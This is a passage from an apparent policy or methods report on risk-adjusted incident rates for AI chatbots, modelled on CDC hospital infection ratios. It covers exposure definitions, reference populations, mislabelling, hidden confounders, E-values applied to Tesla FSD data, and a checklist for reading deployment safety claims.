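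They found substantial differences across several families of models, although two of the smaller, older models showed very little difference in a similar test about films. Some difference will always appear by chance in a small sample. One question was also a doubtful control, because it asked whether the user had heard of the book before, and the conversation could influence the answer.

Specifying more about each simulated person often reduced the differences between the two groups, but adding general facts such as income, education and marital status sometimes increased them. Adding answers to questions closely related to the test worked better. As the groups became more similar, the estimated effect of the chatbot's behaviour changed, which suggests that some of the original estimate came from comparing different people.

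## How to build a risk-adjusted incident rate for an AI system

Bans and staged releases are too irregular to supply a safety figure that a company or regulator could publish every quarter. American hospitals already have such a figure for infections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, divides the number of infections patients catch in each hospital by the number a statistical model predicts. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the 2022 HAI Rebaseline Project* explains the calculation.

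For chatbots, the same calculation is only a proposal. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify a method of analysis, and that nobody has yet validated one. The table compares what CDC does with what a chatbot company might do.

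| Step | Hospital infections (established practice) | A chatbot (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | An infection that meets CDC's written definition | An emergency visit for self-harm |
| Define the exposure | Days with a device such as a catheter, days in hospital, or operations | User-months |
| Record prior risk | Facts about the patient, ward and hospital | Questions at sign-up, or linked medical records |
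| Fit expected rates | A model of all reporting hospitals in 2022 | A model of people using many different chatbots |
| Compare | Observed infections divided by predicted ones, with a 95% interval | The same ratio for self-harm |

### Defining the harm and the exposure

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. In their example, the exposure is a conversation in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm is a reply that encourages these or fails to discourage them. Someone asking about sports scores isn't counted in the denominator, so an influx of casual users can't lower the rate. A narrow definition of exposure therefore partly adjusts for risk before anyone records users' traits.

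No direct count of relevant conversations was available, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that all chatbots' users resemble ChatGPT's, 0.15% of whom show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. On that basis, they estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests of its own models: roughly 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8% from October. This gave an estimated 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate per relevant conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

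The 0.15% is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out of the rate. The fall from 60% to 33% is just the improvement in OpenAI's test results, averaged over the year. It would have been the same regardless of who the users were or what happened to them. Mengesha and colleagues describe their confidence as medium, which seems too high for a trend that depends on one company's tests.

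Measures of exposure can be even more indirect. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, had California's mileage records for self-driving cars but nothing similar for deepfakes, so they counted the stars that users had given eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They conclude that no one can calculate exact risks from current reporting, and suggest that panels of experts instead judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established.

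### Recording risk before first use

A company should record users' risk factors before they start using the product, because anything it measures later may be a result of that use. It also needs the same information about users who come to no harm. CDC can't adjust hospital infection rates for COVID-19, because hospitals report COVID-19 status for patients who caught the infections being counted but not for all patients at risk of them. Similarly, a lawsuit after an AI user's death may reveal that the user had a history of depression, but nobody knows how many other users had the same history.

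The expected number of harms depends only on how many users are in each risk group, so the company could question a random sample of new users instead of attaching a risk label to every account. In the report's opening example, 40% of product B's users are high-risk. With 2,000 answers, the company could estimate that share to within about 2 percentage points, which would put B's expected harm rate within about 4% of the right value. But people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, and it's too late to question existing users before their first conversation.

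### Fitting the expected rates and computing the ratio

Researchers would next have to follow a reference population, people with known traits who use many different chatbots, and count the harms in each risk group. Suppose they find 1 harm per 10,000 user-months among low-risk people and 10 among high-risk people. Product A has 10% high-risk users and B has 40%, so their expected rates are 1.9 and 4.6. These are also the rates observed:

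A: 1.9 / 1.9 = 1

B: 4.6 / 4.6 = 1

B's raw rate was 2.4 times A's, but after adjustment the products look equally safe, as they are.

The ratio needs a confidence interval because the number of harms varies by chance. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96/√O), where O is the number of harms observed, gives the lower and upper limits of an approximate 95% interval. If B's record covers 100,000 user-months, O is 46 and the interval is 0.75 to 1.34. With a million user-months, O is 460 and the interval narrows to 0.91 to 1.10.

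Something may be wrong even if the interval includes 1. CDC discusses a hospital that reported more than twice as many infections as predicted, with an interval around that ratio that includes 1. The difference could be due to chance, and CDC advises caution in drawing conclusions.

The ratio also depends on the reference population. If that population is users of other chatbots, the ratio can show whether one chatbot is worse than others for similar people, but not whether chatbots in general are harmful. If every chatbot doubled its users' risk, the reference rates would double too, and an average product would still score 1. Testing whether chatbots in general are harmful would require a reference population of people who don't use them, and the analyst would again have to ask how users and non-users differed to begin with.

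### Two ways to break it

Now suppose B introduces a questionnaire that wrongly labels half of its low-risk users as high-risk. Only 30% of its users now count as low-risk and 70% count as high-risk:

Expected rate: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3

Ratio: 4.6 / 7.3 = 0.63

B looks 37% safer than expected, although the same people suffered the same harms. Private Medicare plans similarly raise their risk scores when they record diagnoses more thoroughly.

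Refitting the model on the new labels can make A look worse because its competitor mislabelled people. If the analysts pool equal amounts of data from the two products, the expected rate for people labelled high-risk falls from 10 to 6.6, because many of them are really low-risk. A's expected rate then falls to 1.56 and its ratio rises to 1.22, while B's ratio is 0.93.

The ratio can also be wrong when every label is right. Suppose that being socially isolated doubles a person's risk, but nobody records it. In the reference population and among A's users, 20% of each risk group are isolated. Among B's users, 50% are. Taking the risk of someone who isn't isolated as 1, the averages are:

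Reference population: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

B's users: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

B's users therefore suffer 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as many harms as expected from their labels, or 5.75 instead of 4.6. This residual selection makes B look 25% more dangerous than it is. If B also mislabelled its users as before, its ratio would be 5.75 / 7.3 = 0.79, and it would look safer than average even though its users had more harms than expected for their true risk groups.

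### Audits, outside data and fixed definitions

An auditor could catch the mislabelling by picking 200 of B's supposedly high-risk users at random and assessing them by the same method that researchers used for the reference population. About 86 of them (43%) would be low-risk. Correcting the expected rate with that figure would raise B's ratio from 0.63 to about 1, with a sampling margin of error of about 0.1.

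A company that benefits from calling its users high-risk needs an outside auditor to check those labels. Oregon Health Authority's *HAI Internal Validation Guidance* asks hospitals to review and correct their own infection data before the state publishes it, but this kind of self-review is mainly useful for catching honest mistakes.

Auditing labels won't reveal a trait that nobody recorded, but outside data may help, such as a national survey of how common isolation is. Liu and colleagues developed a method for medical prediction models that uses detailed population data on a few traits, like income, and only averages for the rest. It reweights the sample to match the population on the detailed traits, then assumes the worst case for the other traits that influenced who got into the sample. This gives an upper limit on a model's error in the whole population. Nobody has yet adapted the method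 to chatbot incident rates, and it would work only if the sample included every relevant kind of person.

A randomised trial could reveal how much bias remains and perhaps where it comes from. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, compare trial results with observational ones for different kinds of people. If the bias comes from a hidden confounder, it should be larger among people whose choice to use the product is hard to predict from recorded traits, because hidden traits have more influence on those choices. If it comes from people dropping out of the data, it should be larger among those whose dropout is hard to predict. They tested the method on simulated data and on data from the Women's Health Initiative, a large study of hormone therapy.

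A company can also change its ratio by changing its definitions. CDC warns that ratios based on its 2015 reference year aren't comparable with those based on 2022. Hospitals' federal performance reports will therefore show both ratios through at least the 2026 data, according to Quality Reporting Center's *2022 Baseline Healthcare-Associated Infection Measure Results Now Available in Performance Report* (2026). A chatbot company that replaces its risk questionnaire could similarly give new users both versions for a year and publish both ratios.

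### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When nobody can measure the missing trait, an analyst can at least calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value for this purpose. If RR is the risk ratio between two groups, then:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. On arterial roads, Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had 0.31 times as many major collisions per mile as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Since 1 / 0.31 = 3.23, the E-value is 3.23 + √(3.23 × 2.23) = 5.9. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. The table gives both E-values, calculated from Tesla's ratios and intervals for 2025.

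| Type of road | Ratio | E-value | Upper end of interval | E-value for upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.55 | 3.0 | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| Arterial | 0.31 | 5.9 | 0.45 | 3.9 |
| Urban collector | 0.50 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 2.8 |
| Local access | 0.60 | 2.7 | 0.79 | 1.8 |

Suppose the hidden confounder is difficult driving conditions. They could explain away the arterial result if they made a collision 5.9 times as likely and were 5.9 times as common in manual miles as in FSD miles. If one of these numbers were lower, the other would have to be higher. On local access roads, 2.7 for each could be enough. These differences would have to exist within each type of road, since Tesla had already separated the types.

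Even a confounder this strong might not be enough, because the formula assumes the worst case. Two values of 5.9 produce a ratio of 0.31 only if every manual mile is difficult. If instead 25% of manual miles and 5% of FSD miles are difficult, difficult miles would have to be 26 times as risky as easy ones to explain the arterial result, but only 5 times as risky to explain the local one. The confounder could also be a combination of differences in weather, traffic, time of day and driver. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain the whole arterial advantage, but it could plausibly explain the local one.

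An E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists. The gap in collision rates between manually driven Teslas on European and North American highways also has an E-value of 3.0, even though FSD did not cause that gap.

An E-value also doesn't account for measurement error, as VanderWeele and Ding caution. Tesla's rule for deciding whether FSD was active in a crash could bias the ratio even without a confounder. In the chatbot example, B's false ratio of 0.63 has an E-value of 2.6, which might look reassuring even though B's entire advantage comes from wrong labels.

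### Where the insurance analogy breaks down

Health insurers have years of claims to learn from, and next year's patients will mostly have the same diseases. AI systems change much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, AI company staff and academics, estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace, a risk model based on claims from a year ago describes agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can.

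Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from performance tests to help set prices, and that they pool their incident data. Test scores are available before anyone has been harmed, but they don't show who will use the system. A company could account for this by testing its chatbot on the kinds of conversation that low-risk and high-risk people have, then weighting the results by its case mix. Srivastava and Sah's formula for AI risk multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that it causes harm and by the severity of the harm, with no separate term for who the users are.

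Insurers also measure every outcome in money, so they can add the costs of a broken arm and a heart attack. A chatbot's harms might include a suicide and a wrong tax return, and any single total depends on how someone weights them. Counting each kind of harm separately avoids this problem but leaves few cases of the worst kinds. If 4 deaths occur where the model predicted 4, the ratio is 1, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.6. Even that may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes harms occur independently. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a single faulty update could harm many people at once.

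A Medicare member belongs to one plan at a time, but people can use several chatbots, sometimes without giving their names. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey of American adults who had used chatbots for health information. About 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini, so at least 19% had used both. If one of these people is harmed, both companies might count the incident, or neither might.

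Some victims never used the system. When a criminal clones someone's voice to defraud a relative, the relative's risk score doesn't describe the product's users. The relevant case mix is how many users intend to commit crimes, and no sign-up questionnaire will uncover that. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate a trend for voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator, because nobody knows how many people the criminals targeted. They couldn't reach a conclusion for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

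### Privacy and people turned away

A chatbot company that asks users about risk factors such as depression or past suicide attempts would hold information that could hurt them if it leaked or if the company used it for advertising. Some users would lie in their answers or stop using the chatbot. Questioning only a sample would expose fewer people, and an independent body could keep the answers and give the company only totals. But someone would still need sensitive records about individuals to link traits to harms in the reference population.

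Publishing scores could also lead companies to turn vulnerable people away. B could cut its raw rate from 4.6 to 1 by barring all its high-risk users, but its adjusted ratio would stay at 1, so adjustment removes that incentive. If isolation isn't recorded, however, B could lower its adjusted ratio from 1.25 to 0.83 by turning away isolated people. New York's surgeons had the same incentive to turn away patients who were sicker than the risk model estimated.

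However, turning someone away from a chatbot isn't always wrong. A heart patient who is refused surgery loses a treatment, but someone barred from a companion app may be better off, unless they move to a worse one. The ratio can't distinguish these outcomes because the company stops counting people once they leave.

### Which number should a company publish?

Incident rates need adjustment because raw rates make companies look less safe when they serve people who were already at risk. A crisis-support chatbot could be the safest product available for suicidal people and still have the highest raw incident rate. A buyer choosing between two products for the same pupils needs the adjusted comparison.

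Raw figures should appear beside the adjusted rate, partly because total harm matters. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad replies to people seeking help rose by 1.6 million in a year while the rate nearly halved. Raw figures also make manipulation easier to spot. When B mislabelled its users, its observed rate stayed at 4.6 while its expected rate rose to 7.3. The ratio alone would make B look safer, but a reader who saw both rates would ask why its users suddenly appeared so much riskier.

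A company should also answer for the users it attracts. If it designs and advertises a companion app for lonely teenagers, it can foresee that its users will be vulnerable. A ratio of 1 means only that these users do no worse than similar teenagers using other products, which may all lack basic precautions.

Adjustment can hide a fault in the product. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, gives the example of Bodo and Sindhi, which a supposedly multilingual chatbot may handle badly if its training data contained little of either language. If most chatbots give Sindhi speakers worse medical advice, a model fitted to chatbot users will predict more harm among Sindhi speakers. A company's chatbot could then harm them at that higher rate and still score 1. The model should adjust only for risk that people would have had without the product.

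Companies should publish the number of harms, the exposure, and the observed and expected rates for each risk group, as well as the overall ratio. The group rates would show whether vulnerable people have poor results despite a good average. A ratio cannot determine the company's responsibility for those people.

### A checklist for reading a deployment claim

1. What counts as a harm, and who has to notice and report it before it enters the figures?
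2. What is the denominator, and could it grow without more people being at risk?
3. Who is in the comparison group, and what would have happened to the users without the system?
4. Who recorded the users' risk, and did they do it before first use and in the same way for everyone?
5. Has the expected rate changed while the observed rate stayed the same?
6. How many harms is the claim based on, and how wide is the interval?
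7. Which unrecorded difference could explain the result, and is there evidence that it exists?
8. Who has left, refused to take part or been turned away?
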